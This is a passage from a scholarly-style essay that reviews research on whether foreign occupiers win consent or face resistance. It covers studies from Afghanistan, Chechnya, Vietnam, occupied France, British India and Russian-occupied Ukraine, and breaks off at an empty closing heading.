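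The survey also contains some evidence for Hechter. Among men who reported harm by foreign forces, those whom the foreigners later approached, usually with a payment of around 2,500 dollars, were hardly more pro-Taliban than men who had suffered no harm. The payments were associated with a shift of 0.91 standard deviations away from the Taliban, more than twice the size of the asymmetry. This surprised Lyall and colleagues, who had expected good deeds by outsiders to have little effect. However, the foreigners approached only 16 percent of the men who reported harm by them and tended to avoid hostile villages, so the men they compensated may have been the easiest to win over. By comparison, the Taliban approached more than 60 percent of the people they had harmed.

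In a later randomized trial, reported in *Can Economic Assistance Shape Combatant Support in Wartime?* (2020), Lyall, Zhou and Imai gave vocational training, cash, both or neither to 2,597 young people in Kandahar, in southern Afghanistan. Training alone modestly improved livelihoods but had little effect on which side they supported. Cash alone raised support for the government, but only briefly. This counts against the idea that an occupier can simply buy support, but Hechter's theory is about years of competent and fair government, which a short aid programme cannot provide.

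### Occupation and suicide attacks

The Carnegie Council's *Cutting the Fuse* (2010) recounts that the political scientist Robert Pape argued in a 2005 book that nationalist resistance to occupation, rather than Islamic extremism, drives suicide terrorism. In the Los Angeles Times' *What triggers the suicide bomber* (2010), Pape reported that he and his colleagues had analysed more than 2,200 suicide attacks since 1980. They identified the ideology of 32 successful attackers in Lebanon between 1982 and 1989, 22 of whom were communists or socialists. The Arabist (2010) quotes Pape as saying that almost all of the terrorism stops when foreign forces leave.

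Critics raised two main objections, and both appear in *Time to Put Dying to Win Out to Pasture* (Duck of Minerva, 2013). First, Pape counts so many situations as occupation, including separatist conflicts and foreign troops whom the host government invited, that the word loses much of its meaning. Second, he studies only places where suicide attacks occurred. Suppose, with invented numbers, that nine of the world's ten suicide campaigns took place under occupation, but that there were ninety occupations in all. Nine in ten occupations would then have had no such campaign. To estimate the effect of occupation, a researcher must compare how often campaigns occur with and without it.

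Tests on wider data have partly supported Pape. Researchers separated foreign occupations from conflicts in which a group seeks independence from its own state, and found that only foreign occupations had a strong and consistent effect on suicide attacks. *A supply-side view of suicide terrorism*, James Piazza's comparison across countries, also found that occupation predicted attacks, but so did religious diversity and the type of terrorist group. Democracies were no more likely than other states to be targets, contrary to Pape's view that terrorists choose democracies because voters can make their governments withdraw.

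If occupation and suicide attacks are linked, the cause could be something other than nationalism. *Foreign Military Interventions and Suicide Attacks* lists three possible reasons. Foreign troops may provoke a nationalist backlash that makes extreme tactics acceptable, give attackers more and better targets, or be so strong and well defended that weak groups resort to suicide bombing. Only the first supports the view that people resist because the ruler is foreign.

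Iraq suggests that a group's weakness affects whether it uses suicide attacks. A Washington Examiner article defending the occupation thesis points out that Sunni groups there used them while the Mahdi Army, a powerful Shia militia, did not, though both faced the same American occupation. The article concedes that occupations before the 1980s produced no comparable campaigns, so the spread of the tactic must be part of the explanation. Suicide attackers are also a tiny minority, so their numbers are poor evidence of what the rest of an occupied population thinks.

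### Acceptance, resignation and legitimacy

Most people under foreign rule neither attack it nor support it openly. They may have given up hope of removing the ruler, think the ruler better than the alternatives, or believe the ruler has a right to govern. These attitudes look alike in ordinary times, but they should lead to different behaviour when circumstances change.

| | Why people obey | When they would stop | Behaviour that would reveal it |
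|---|---|---|---|
| Resignation | They fear punishment or think resistance hopeless | When the ruler looks weak | Sudden revolt or desertion once punishment is unlikely |
| Acceptance | The ruler provides more than the alternatives would | When services get worse or a better ruler appears | Cooperation that rises and falls with the quality of government |
| Legitimacy | They think the ruler has a right to be obeyed | When they lose that belief | Obedience that is costly and unobserved, even when government is going badly |

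Good services are most likely to produce acceptance. Levi (2019) argues that a government's trustworthiness, including its record of providing services, may be necessary for people to think it legitimate but is not sufficient. Hechter's claim that foreign rule can become *legitimate* is therefore harder to establish than the claim that good government reduces resistance, which the comparison of Taiwan and Korea addresses.

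Public displays of loyalty are weak evidence that people accept foreign rule. In 1942 more than 400,000 Taiwanese applied for about 1,000 places as volunteers in the Japanese army, but officials and police had pressed young men to apply. They did the same in Korea, where some 300,000 people applied for about 6,000 places in 1943 despite the country's stronger record of resistance. The welcome that Taiwanese crowds gave Chinese troops in 1945 is more informative, because Japan had surrendered and could no longer punish anyone. It suggests that few Taiwanese had thought Japan had a right to rule them, even though the island had been calm.

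Secret behaviour can also reveal what people privately think. Lyall and colleagues expect public attitudes to predict open acts, such as joining a demonstration or a militia, and private attitudes to predict hidden ones, such as passing information to soldiers or joining the insurgents. An occupier that receives many anonymous tips probably has some real support, though informers may also want money or revenge on a neighbour.

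Experiments can also control the ruler's power to punish. In Liberia, where foreign peacekeepers and village chiefs both had authority, the political scientist Rob Blair asked villagers to contribute to public goods and varied who encouraged them. The economist Chris Blattman reports that obedience depended on both how legitimate people thought an authority was and how much contact they had had with it. However, peacekeepers usually arrive by agreement, so villagers may obey them more readily than they would a conqueror.

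An authority can lose legitimacy by punishing acts that people approve of. *Moral Agreement With Punished Acts Decreases Perceptions of Punisher Legitimacy* (2025) reports five experiments in which people thought less of an authority that did this and became less willing to obey the law. The experiments did not involve foreign rulers, but if the finding extends to them, even a scrupulously fair trial of a captured insurgent could make an occupier less legitimate in the eyes of people who admire the resistance.

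## The view that coercion and local collaborators make conquest pay

Liberman's *Does Conquest Pay?* (1996) argues that a ruthless conqueror can take a great deal from a modern industrial country without protecting its people, governing them well or promising to leave. People who hate an occupier may still go to work, because the alternative is hunger or prison.

Liberman thinks modernization helps the conqueror at least as much as the resistance. A richer country has more to take, and its wealth passes through factories, banks and tax offices that keep written accounts. Few of its people grow their own food, so an occupier that controls jobs and rations can starve those who refuse to work. Telephones and railways help resisters organize, but they also help the police find them. Liberman therefore rejects the view that nationalism has made industrial countries worthless to invaders, which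 holds that people will strike, sabotage machines and work slowly, and that the occupier will spend more on policing than it collects.

His definition of profit excludes the cost of winning the war and the cost of other states' responses, such as sanctions or invasion. He accepts that conquest usually loses money once those costs are included. He claims only that a conqueror already in control can extract more than it spends on staying in control.

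Liberman tests this view on five occupations or empires: Belgium and Luxembourg in the First World War, the Ruhr and Rhineland in 1923–24, the Japanese empire, Western Europe under Nazi Germany, and Eastern Europe under the Soviet Union. He concludes that, by a conservative estimate, a conquered country is worth half as much as a committed ally with an economy of the same size.

He blames a lack of ruthlessness for two cases that went badly for the occupier, at least at first. French and Belgian troops entered the Ruhr, Germany's main coal district, in January 1923 because Germany had fallen behind on its reparations. Miners and railwaymen refused to work for them, and the German government printed money to pay the strikers. In response, the occupiers expelled well over 100,000 people and cut the district off from the rest of Germany. The government gave up in September, when its currency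 was nearly worthless, and the mine owners then agreed to deliver coal.

Belgium is harder to explain this way. German troops killed thousands of civilians there and in northern France in 1914, and the occupiers later deported about 120,000 Belgian workers. Germany did hold back eventually, ending the deportations after protests at home and abroad. But if an occupation counts as too gentle whenever it fails to pay, no case could contradict the theory.

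### How France paid for its own occupation

Nazi Germany drew more income from France than from any other country it conquered. The armistice of June 1940 put the north and the Atlantic coast under German military administration. Marshal Philippe Pétain's government, based in Vichy, kept the south until German troops occupied it too in November 1942. His government also ran economic policy in both zones, though its laws needed German approval to apply in the German zone.

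Germany charged France far more for the occupation than the occupation cost. The charge began at 20 million marks a day, or 400 million francs at an exchange rate that greatly overvalued the mark. *How Occupied France Financed Its Own Exploitation in World War II* (Occhino, Oosterlinck and White 2006) describes how the French central bank credited the money to a German account, which the Germans used to buy war goods and other products in France.

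| Year | Payments to Germany (billion francs) | Share of French GDP |
|---|---|---|
| 1940 (from June) | 81.6 | 19.5% |
| 1941 | 144.3 | 36.8% |
| 1942 | 156.7 | 36.9% |
| 1943 | 273.6 | 55.5% |
| 1944 (until the liberation) | 206.3 | 27.9% |

After adjusting for inflation, Occhino and colleagues put the total at 111 percent of France's 1939 GDP. Germany's reparations from 1923 to 1931 came to 83 percent of one year's GDP, and Germany borrowed more from abroad in that period than it paid in reparations.

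The French percentages are probably somewhat too high, because official GDP left out a large black market and the official price index used to adjust for inflation rose more slowly than actual prices. But the percentages exclude outright looting. The economic historian Alan Milward, whom Occhino and colleagues cite, valued the loot at 154 billion francs in 1938 prices, about a third of it military equipment.

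Germany left Vichy to raise the money. About 30 percent of the total came from taxes, 36 percent from borrowing and 34 percent from newly created money. Vichy's finance ministers feared inflation, so they tried to take the new money out of circulation by selling government bonds. They held down dividends and share prices to make shares less attractive, and pressed the banks to buy bonds. Short-term government bonds made up a third of the banks' bond and bill portfolios in 1938 and 90 percent by the end of 1943. Vichy also controlled wages. By 1944, wages had risen by about 60 percent and official prices by 150 percent, so a typical wage bought about a third less than before the war.

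Germany took workers as well as money. In the autumn of 1943 about 1.4 million French people were working in Germany, roughly a tenth of the French labour force. More than half were prisoners of war. Vichy had earlier tried to exchange three skilled volunteers for each prisoner released. Too few volunteered, and in February 1943 it introduced compulsory labour service. Many young men joined the resistance to avoid it. The draft also disrupted production in France, since factories that lost their workers could not fill German orders. Albert Speer, the German munitions minister, eventually exempted workers in plants that supplied Germany.

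Yves Bouthillier, Vichy's first finance minister, cooperated with the Germans because he believed that an accommodating French government would be easier on the country than direct German administration. Other French officials cooperated because they hoped for a good position in a Europe that Germany seemed certain to dominate. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Currying Maximum Favor*, French leaders who expected Britain to surrender handed over far more money and labour than the armistice required.

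### Did the occupation of France pay?

According to Occhino and colleagues, Milward estimated that Germany's revenue from all the occupied countries equaled 40 percent of its own tax revenue, and that France supplied 42 percent of that occupation revenue. France alone therefore added about 17 percent to what German taxpayers provided. Liberman found that France supplied about half the income Germany took from Western Europe, although Germany took proportionally more from the Dutch, the Belgians and the Norwegians. The later research supports Liberman's main point that the sums were very large and that nationalism did little to reduce them.

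But Germany was taking a growing share of a shrinking French economy. France's GDP in current francs rose 14 percent between 1939 and 1943, while official prices rose at least 17 percent a year. Real output therefore fell by more than a third, even before correcting for the weaknesses of the price index, though the black market made up some of the loss. Liberman attributes the decline to shortages of raw materials rather than to resistance.

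Occhino and colleagues also used a model of economic growth to estimate the burden on the French, and found that the payments were equivalent to cutting consumption by 16 percent for twenty years. The model assumes that households can foresee the future and are all identical, so it can't show how the burden was divided among them. According to The Wilson Quarterly (2008), they concluded in the version published that year that France had probably reached the "maximum degree of exploitation that is feasible when a state is left intact".

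Germany could take so much from France partly because it had left intact the ministries, tax offices and banks that collected the money. The occupation lasted only four years, too short to show whether France could have kept paying on this scale.

### French officials and police

Germany needed few of its own people to run France. At most a few thousand German officials supervised the French administration, in a country of about 40 million. According to Chemins de mémoire's *German police and agents in Occupied France*, very few members of the Gestapo, the Nazi political police, went there. At first, mainly the army's field police carried out the repression. In 1942 about twenty field police groups of about a hundred men each, or roughly one man for every 20,000 inhabitants, transferred to the Nazi security police, which had taken over the job.

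The Germans could manage with so few people in France because the armistice obliged French officials to cooperate with the German military authorities. The Germans did not have enough police to carry out the July 1942 arrests in and around Paris alone. French police arrested about 13,000 Jews for deportation, including more than 4,000 children.

Germany backed the arrangement with force. It had about 100,000 soldiers in the occupied zone in December 1941, and it still held more than 900,000 French prisoners of war, whose families had good reason to want the French government to stay on good terms with Germany.

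In August 1944, as Allied armies approached, the same Paris police went on strike, then seized their own headquarters and fought the German garrison. Many of them had presumably resigned themselves to obeying because they expected Germany to win.

### Robinson's theory of collaboration

European empires governed far more people than Germany did in France, and for far longer. The British historian Ronald Robinson argued in a 1972 essay that these empires depended on local collaborators from beginning to end. He used "collaboration" to mean a bargain, without the suggestion of treason that the word acquired in the Second World War. Europeans had too few soldiers and too little money to govern Asia and Africa alone, so they offered local elites trade, weapons, offices or protection from rivals in return for taxes and order.

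In Robinson's theory, each collaborator has to keep two bargains, one with the Europeans and one with his own society, much like Downes's imposed rulers. A chief who collects taxes for the empire needs enough in return to reward his followers. But Robinson thought that skilled politicians on both sides could keep such bargains going for decades.

The theory also offers an explanation of when empires expand and end. Britain traded with Egypt and lent it money for years without governing it, then invaded in 1882 when a nationalist movement threatened the Egyptian rulers Britain had worked through. Many colonies became independent after 1945, once nationalist parties had drawn away so many collaborators that the imperial power would have needed much more of its own force to stay.

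Around 1900 the Indian Civil Service, which filled the senior posts in British India, had about 1,000 members, nearly all of them British. About 75,000 British soldiers were also there, which made roughly one Briton in government service for every 4,000 of India's nearly 300 million people. The famous ratio of one senior official for every 300,000 Indians understates the British presence because it leaves out the soldiers. Indians did nearly all the other work of government, making up two thirds of the army, almost all of the police, and the huge staff of clerks and village officials who assessed and collected the taxes.

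Robinson's claim that empires needed collaborators is hard to dispute, since no conqueror has governed a large population without them. The more useful questions are what kind of help a ruler can get, what the ruler must give in return, and when people stop helping.

### Direct and indirect rule

A conqueror can govern through its own officials, which is called direct rule, or through existing local officials and institutions, which is called indirect rule. Britain did both in India. Hereditary princes kept their thrones across about two fifths of the territory, where roughly a fifth of the people lived. They ran their own law courts and taxes, while Britain controlled their foreign relations and kept an adviser in each of the larger states.

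Indirect rule is cheap, and local rulers know things that foreigners would take years to learn, such as who owns which field or which families are feuding. People may also direct some of their anger about taxes at the local ruler instead of the empire. In occupied France, the political scientists Jeremy Ferwerda and Nicholas Miller found less resistance just inside the zone Vichy governed than just across the line in the zone the Germans governed, though other scholars dispute their result.

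The main disadvantage of relying on local collaborators is their divided loyalty. A local official can keep some of the taxes, use the conqueror's soldiers to settle private scores, or warn relatives that the police are coming. Foreigners who rely on him for information have few ways of finding out. He may also change sides. In 1857 Indian soldiers of the Bengal Army, which had conquered much of northern India for Britain, mutinied and set off a rebellion that took more than a year to suppress. Britain afterwards kept about one British soldier for every two Indian ones and gave British troops most of the artillery, which made India safer to hold but more expensive.

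Indirect rule also requires local leaders whom people already obey. Most Igbo communities in south-eastern Nigeria had no powerful chiefs, so British officials appointed some. The new chiefs had power over their neighbours but little standing among them, and several grew rich from bribes. In 1929 thousands of women, who feared that the British were about to tax them, attacked the chiefs' courts and forced many of the chiefs to resign. Troops and police killed about fifty of the women. The British then spent years studying how these communities had governed themselves.

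### What Chechen units added in Chechnya

Russia began its second war against Chechen separatists in 1999. Its forces regularly carried out sweeps, surrounding a village, searching the houses and detaining suspected insurgents. Russian soldiers conducted some sweeps alone, and Chechens who had sided with Moscow conducted others. Lyall (2010), in *Are Coethnics More Effective Counterinsurgents?*, compared insurgent attacks after each kind of sweep between 2000 and 2005. Attacks fell by about 40 percent after Chechen sweeps, relative to similar sweeps by Russians.

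The Russians had better equipment, so firepower doesn't explain the difference. According to Good Authority's *Ethnic identity and insurgent violence*, Lyall favours the explanation that Chechen soldiers could identify insurgents more accurately and make more believable threats against them and their families. On this account, the collaborators' local knowledge made coercion more effective but did not necessarily make the government more popular.

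Nobody assigned the sweeps at random, and commanders may have sent Chechen units to villages where they had contacts or expected quick results. Comparing similar sweeps reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it. Many of the pro-Russian Chechens were also former insurgents, so some of their success may have come from knowing how their old comrades operated, which not every Chechen recruit would know.

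Survey evidence from Afghanistan supports this. *Coethnic Bias and Wartime Informing* reports a survey of about 2,700 people in 100 villages on their attitudes to a programme through which the NATO-led force recruited informants. People tended to favour cooperating with members of their own ethnic group, and ethnicity also affected whether they expected retaliation for informing. The pattern was strongest among Tajiks. But the survey measured attitudes rather than actual informing, which few people would admit to an interviewer.

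Akhmad Kadyrov, a cleric who had backed the separatists in the first Chechen war, switched to Moscow's side and became Chechnya's leader. After a bomb killed him in 2004, power passed to his son Ramzan, who built up armed units loyal to himself and came to rely on Moscow for most of his budget. Russia got a quieter Chechnya, but it has to keep paying Kadyrov and tolerate a lot from him.

### Brooks's objections

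The international relations scholar Alex Danchev was not convinced by Liberman. In *Vassals can be good for you*, he asked whether conquest paid in Bosnia, Chechnya, Gaza or Sumatra. The objection is somewhat misplaced, because none of those places was a rich industrial economy, and Liberman never claimed that conquering poor ones was profitable.

Brooks (1999) makes more serious objections in *The Globalization of Production and the Changing Benefits of Conquest*. First, Liberman could study only countries that an invader had conquered and held. A population that will sacrifice a lot to keep an invader out may also be harder to exploit afterwards. France, which fell in six weeks in 1940, may therefore be a poor guide to what Germany could have taken from Britain, which it never conquered. But France also fell because its generals made bad decisions, and those decisions are poor evidence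 of how its workers would behave.

Brooks also thinks Liberman's only case from after 1945 is his weakest. The Soviet Union took a great deal from East Germany just after the war, but it later subsidized its allies. A RAND study estimated that the whole Soviet empire cost up to 3 percent of Soviet output in 1980, with nearly two thirds of that going to Eastern Europe. Liberman replies in his book that the allies spent even more on their own armies, which added to Soviet power. Brooks doubts that Polish, Czechoslovak or Hungarian soldiers would have been reliable in a war, especially since Soviet troops had invaded two of those countries.

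Brooks mainly argues that advanced economies have become harder to seize, even if nobody resists. Production is now spread over many countries. A conqueror might capture a factory that makes gearboxes, but the engines and body panels come from elsewhere, and foreign firms will look for a safer supplier. Money can also leave the country before an army arrives. When Iraqi troops searched the banks of Kuwait City in 1990, the deposits had already been transferred abroad electronically.

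An occupier also has trouble exploiting an economy that depends on knowledge. It can ship a machine home, but the machine may be of little use without the people trained to run it. A supervisor can easily see whether a miner is digging, but often can't tell whether an engineer is thinking about a problem or avoiding work. Closer supervision tends to discourage new ideas. Investors will not put money into risky ventures that an occupier might confiscate.

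These arguments are plausible deductions, but no conquest of such an economy has tested them. Brooks says none is decisive alone. He also accepts Liberman's point that information technology helps governments watch people, a point that has become more important since 1999. A conqueror may not care about long-run innovation if it needs shells, food and labour for the next two years, as Germany did.

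### How Russia has governed occupied Ukraine

Russia took control of large parts of southern and eastern Ukraine after launching its full-scale invasion in February 2022. In Donetsk and Luhansk, it already had local administrations and police, which it had supported since 2014. In the south it had to find collaborators quickly. On 11 March soldiers abducted the mayor of Melitopol, Ivan Fedorov. Halyna Danylchenko, a city councillor, took over with Russian backing. In the Kherson region Russia installed Volodymyr Saldo, a former mayor of Kherson city.

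Too few Ukrainians were willing to collaborate as Saldo did in Kherson and his counterpart did in Zaporizhzhia. By July 2022 officials from Russia headed the regional governments under both men, and Russia was recruiting teachers at home because many Ukrainian teachers refused to work under the occupation. Collaborating was also dangerous. In June a car bomb killed an official in Saldo's administration, and the attacks continued. Russia moved towards direct rule partly because it lacked the collaborators to rule indirectly, and partly because it wanted to make these regions part of Russia. It annexed them on paper that September.

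The United Nations human rights office documented 864 arbitrary detentions by Russian forces in the first fifteen months, and more than nine in ten of the detainees it interviewed described torture or other ill-treatment. Russia also tied pensions, medical care and the right to stay to Russian citizenship, and by March 2025 it said it had issued about 3.5 million passports in the annexed regions. This is close to Liberman's idea that an occupier can control a modern population because it depends on wages and public services. The number of passports is weak evidence of loyalty, however. When Ukrainian troops retook the city of Kherson in November 2022, after eight months of occupation, crowds came out to cheer them.

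Russia's occupation of Ukrainian territory probably doesn't pay, even by Liberman's narrow definition. Russia shipped out grain, which is easy to take. But its siege of Mariupol wrecked two steelworks that had made more than a third of Ukraine's steel, and Moscow heavily subsidizes the regional administrations. Russia's aims were mainly political and strategic, so the case doesn't show that a conqueror seeking profit would have failed.

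The Zaporizhzhia nuclear power plant, the largest in Europe, illustrates Brooks's point about skilled workers. Russian troops captured it in March 2022 with its six reactors largely intact. Russia pressed the staff to sign contracts with its own nuclear company and eventually barred those who refused. The staff fell from about 11,500 before the war to about 4,500 by early 2024. The last reactor had stopped supplying electricity in September 2022, mainly because of the fighting and damaged power lines. But restarting the plant would also require experienced operators, and many of them had left.

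## Does violence against civilians suppress resistance or increase it?

Liberman thinks a ruthless occupier can frighten people into obedience, while Hechter's theory implies that arbitrary punishment destroys whatever consent an occupier has. Kalyvas (2006), in *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, argues that the result depends mainly on how an armed group chooses its victims. Selective violence targets individuals for what they did, as when an army shoots a man who carried messages for the insurgents. Indiscriminate violence, such as shelling his street, targets people because of where they live or which group they belong to.

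Selective violence can still kill many people. The Vietcong, the communist insurgents in South Vietnam, assassinated as many as 50,000 people in about fifteen years, by one estimate Kalyvas cites. His theory is about civil wars, but many of his examples come from occupied countries, where locals fought on both sides.

### Why control of territory decides who informs

Insurgents hide among civilians, so the stronger side often can't find them. The CIA estimated that fewer than 1 percent of nearly two million small American and allied operations in Vietnam from 1966 to 1968 made contact with the enemy. Local people often know who the insurgents are, but they may not say.

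Kalyvas doubts that political sympathies explain much of what civilians do. A Vietnamese farmer might attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning, and each side would count him as a supporter. Kalyvas assumes that most people mainly want to survive and therefore cooperate with whoever can protect and punish them, while a small minority will take large risks for a cause.

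The main risk of informing is retaliation. Armies often hide their informers under hoods, but in a small village people can guess who talked. In one Greek village that Kalyvas studied, so many people recognized the hooded man helping the Germans that he had to take his hood off. The victim's relatives seldom kill the informer themselves. They are more likely to denounce him to the other side, which can act only if it can reach him.

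Suppose a villager knows which of her neighbours works for the insurgents. If she stays silent, she gains and loses nothing. If she informs and the occupier arrests him, she gains 10 points (the numbers are invented), perhaps from a reward or the end of an old feud. If the insurgents kill her for informing, she loses 100.

Where the occupier is dominant, it acts on 80 percent of tips, and the insurgents punish 3 percent of informers. Informing is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.03 × 100 = 5 points, so she informs. Where the two sides are equally strong, the occupier acts on half the tips and the insurgents punish a quarter of informers. Informing is now worth 5 − 25 = −20 points, so she stays silent, even if she dislikes the insurgents just as much. Real people may be bolder when the risk is small. Kalyvas thinks they tend to treat a very low chance of death as zero, and Greeks he interviewed compared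 this to the way many of their neighbours drove.

Kalyvas divides a country at war into five zones of control. The table applies his predictions to an occupation.

| Zone | Who controls it | What civilians do | Predicted violence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Occupier, fully | Almost nobody helps the insurgents | None by the occupier; any insurgent violence is indiscriminate |
| 2 | Occupier, mostly | Some help the insurgents, and others inform on them | Selective violence by the occupier |
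| 3 | Both sides equally | Many help one side or the other, but few dare to inform | Little selective violence by either side |
| 4 | Insurgents, mostly | Some help the occupier, and others inform on them | Selective violence by the insurgents; indiscriminate violence by the occupier |
| 5 | Insurgents, fully | Almost nobody helps the occupier | None by the insurgents; indiscriminate violence by the occupier |

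The most surprising prediction is that there is little selective violence in zone 3, where the two sides are most evenly matched and one might expect the most killing. Kalyvas and Matthew Kocher tested the theory in *The Dynamics of Violence in Vietnam*, using American ratings of who controlled each hamlet. They found that the Vietcong did most of their selective killing in hamlets they mostly but not fully controlled, and that there was less violence in evenly contested hamlets.

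Selective violence can work even when it punishes the wrong people. But people must at least believe that somebody is selecting the victims, according to an Air University Press review of the book. When the Vietcong executed four alleged government agents in one village, nobody there could tell whether the charge was true, and nobody dared to ask. Local informers help create this belief even when they lie, because outsiders assume that a neighbour would know.

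### Why indiscriminate violence should backfire

A threat works only if people can avoid the punishment by obeying. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a man who stays at home has a 1 percent chance of dying in a year of war, while an insurgent has a 10 percent chance. Fear should keep most men at home. If the occupier then burns villages after every ambush, the risk at home might rise to 8 percent. Joining the insurgents would now add 2 percentage points of risk instead of 9, and the man may also want to avenge a brother killed in the reprisals.

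Insurgents can make joining them safer than staying out. The sociologist Jan Gross, whom Kalyvas cites, writes that members of the resistance in occupied Poland often had better forged papers than other people and had rehearsed their answers to police questions. If the Germans caught them in a round-up, the organization might find money for a bribe. People who had done nothing wrong were less careful because they expected the police to release them, and this mistake was often fatal.

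Terror may work better for a dictator with no armed rival, because frightened people have nobody to turn to. Kalyvas limits his claim to wars in which a rival exists, and even there he calls it a conjecture. He thinks armies use indiscriminate violence anyway because it takes little effort and they lack the information to be selective. He expects them to become more selective as a war goes on.

Stories of atrocity and revenge are weak evidence that violence against civilians increases resistance. After German tanks razed the Russian village of Liakhovo, the number of partisan bands in the surrounding region rose from thirty-nine to seventy-four, but the historian Alexander Hill found that the partisans had split their bands in half because large groups had become too dangerous. Hill judged that German repression held the partisans down until the autumn of 1943, when it was becoming obvious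 that Germany was losing.

### Shelling in Chechnya

*Does Indiscriminate Violence Incite Insurgent Attacks?* (Lyall 2009) studies Russian artillery fire in Chechnya because its targets were close to random. Between 2000 and 2005, gunners at the Shali base fired at irregular intervals without evidence of enemy movement, under a doctrine meant to keep insurgents from moving safely. Lyall attributes most of the shelling from the other base, Khankala, to accidents and drunken soldiers.

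Shells hit 73 of the 147 settlements within range of the two bases at least once. Lyall matched the settlement hit in each of 159 strikes with a similar one that was not shelled over the same period. The paired settlements were alike in traits such as population, poverty, altitude and the presence of a Russian garrison, and in how many insurgent attacks and Russian sweeps they had recently experienced. He then counted insurgent attacks in the ninety days before and after each strike.

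Attacks in the shelled settlements fell from an average of 2.11 to 1.50. In settlements that were not shelled, they fell from 2.15 to 2.05, which shows roughly what would have happened without the shelling. The shelled settlements therefore had 0.51 fewer attacks than expected, a reduction of 24 percent. Attacks fell more after strikes that killed people than after strikes that killed no one, the opposite of what one would expect if deaths mainly provoked revenge.

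Lyall's explanation is that shelling showed the insurgents could not protect anyone. Villagers may then blame them for drawing fire, ask them to leave, or side with the government for safety. He expects this mainly where insurgents depend on local people and have no foreign backer.

He also checked whether the insurgents had moved their attacks to neighbouring villages. Attacks fell by about 7 percent in villages within five kilometres of a shelled settlement, and by 6 percent in villages near the unshelled ones. This rules out a large shift to neighbouring villages, but not revenge in a distant town or a year later. Insurgents were most likely to make their first attack within two weeks of a strike, which is some evidence against a long delay.

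Even if Lyall's estimates are right, the military benefit of the shelling was small compared with the harm. He estimates that it prevented about 81 attacks, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 28 to 136, saving the lives of about 71 soldiers and pro-Russian militiamen. The same strikes killed at least 265 people. He warns against drawing conclusions about the whole war from ninety-day periods. The Russians also never seriously tried to win people over, so the study can't show whether that would have reduced attacks more.

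### Bombing in South Vietnam

Kocher, Pepinsky and Kalyvas (2011) reached the opposite conclusion in *Aerial Bombing and Counterinsurgency in the Vietnam War*. They studied more than 10,000 hamlets, nearly all of rural South Vietnam, from July to December 1969. To measure who controlled each hamlet, they used a five-point rating, from fully government to fully insurgent, based on questionnaires that American officers stationed in each district regularly answered. They counted a hamlet as bombed if an air strike landed within two kilometres of its centre.

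The United States bombed fully insurgent hamlets about ten times as often as fully government ones, so bombing and insurgent control would be correlated even if bombing had no effect. Kocher and colleagues therefore compared hamlets that had the same control rating in July. Of the fully insurgent hamlets, 74 percent of those near a September air strike were still fully insurgent in December, compared with 51 percent of the rest. Of the moderately insurgent hamlets, 39 percent of those bombed had become contested or come under government control, compared with nearly half of the rest.

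Pilots may still have bombed places where the insurgents were about to gain ground anyway, so the researchers adjusted for insurgent strength in the surrounding district and matched bombed hamlets with similar unbombed ones. They also used who controlled each hamlet in July and August to predict which ones the Americans would bomb in September, and measured the effect of that predicted bombing. The result held each time. The last method is the least convincing, because who controlled a hamlet in the summer could affect who controlled it in December for reasons unrelated to bombing.

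Dell and Querubin (2017), in *Nation Building Through Foreign Intervention*, make this objection and offer a better test. From 1970, a mainframe computer combined the answers to 169 questions about each hamlet into a security score from 1 to 5, which planners used as one guide to where to bomb. The program rounded results to whole numbers, so on one component of the score, a hamlet with 4.4999 received a 4 and a hamlet with 4.5001 received a 5, although the difference between them was negligible. The planners never saw the unrounded numbers, which Dell and Querubin reconstructed from old data tapes and uncatalogued documents.

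Hamlets just below a rounding threshold looked less secure and suffered more strikes. In the next quarter, the share of months with air or artillery fire near people's homes was 5.4 percentage points higher for these hamlets than for those just above the threshold. The average was 28 percent. The two groups had been alike before. In 1969, when the computer produced scores but the planners did not receive them, being below a threshold made no difference to bombing.

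Dell and Querubin followed the hamlets until the American withdrawal in early 1973. Compared with no strikes at all, an average level of bombing had these effects:

- The chance that a village had a squad of local guerrillas rose by 27 percentage points, from a sample average of 38 percent.
- The chance that the Vietcong's political organization was active rose by 25 points.
- The chance of a Vietcong attack in a given month rose by 9 points.
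- The chance that the local government collected taxes fell by 25 points.
- Access to primary school fell by 16 points, and participation in non-communist civic organizations by 13.

These estimates are imprecise. The 95 percent confidence interval for the effect on guerrilla squads runs from about 5 to 49 points, so the direction of the effect is much clearer than its size. The estimates also apply only to hamlets that the Americans bombed because of a rounded score. Planners who knew of an important target would have bombed it whatever the score, and those strikes may have worked better.

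The bombing failed to weaken the insurgency and also damaged the state that the United States was trying to build. National Security Adviser Walt Rostow had wanted to convince peasants that the central government was the "wave of the future", but that government became less able to tax or teach people in the bombed hamlets. Some American strategists had hoped that bombing would drive people into the cities, where the state could control them more easily, but few moved.

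Dell and Querubin also compared hamlets on either side of a boundary between two military regions. The US Army commanded one region and relied on heavy firepower, while the Marines commanded the other, placing small units in villages and building schools and roads. Hamlets on the Marines' side suffered fewer attacks, and people there had a better opinion of the Americans and of their own government. The Army and the Marines differed in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the one based on rounding.

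### What people do decades later

Much of the research on long-term effects concerns the Soviet Union. In the 1940s Stalin's security services fought a nationalist insurgency in western Ukraine and deported more than 250,000 people to Siberia. The insurgency was over by the early 1950s. But the political scientists Arturas Rozenas, Sebastian Schutte and Yuri Zhukov found that communities that lost more people to deportation were less likely to vote for pro-Russian parties about sixty years later.

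Rozenas and Zhukov also studied the famine of 1932–34, which killed over three million people in Ukraine. Communities that suffered more from it behaved more loyally towards Moscow while Moscow could credibly threaten to punish them again. When the threat weakened, they became more hostile than other communities. We would expect resigned people to behave this way. A researcher who measured only behaviour under Stalin would have concluded that the terror worked.

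Families can pass this hostility on. Stalin deported the entire Crimean Tatar population in 1944, and many died of hunger and disease. When Noam Lupu and Leonid Peisakhin surveyed several generations of Crimean Tatars in 2014, they found that the descendants of those who had suffered most were more hostile to Russia and more active in politics. By contrast, Zhukov and Roya Talibova found that places where Stalin's police had arrested more people now have lower turnout at elections. A speculative explanation is that the Tatars could act on their anger politically because they had kept a common identity and their own leaders, whereas many of Stalin's other victims had no such organization.

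Chechnya may be another example. Stalin deported the Chechens in 1944 as well, and the survivors could not return until the late 1950s. Dzhokhar Dudayev and Aslan Maskhadov, who led the separatists in the 1990s, both spent their childhoods in exile.

An occupier that plans to leave within a few years may not care how people's grandchildren will vote, but any friendly government it leaves behind will need support from people who remember the occupation.

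### What could reconcile the results

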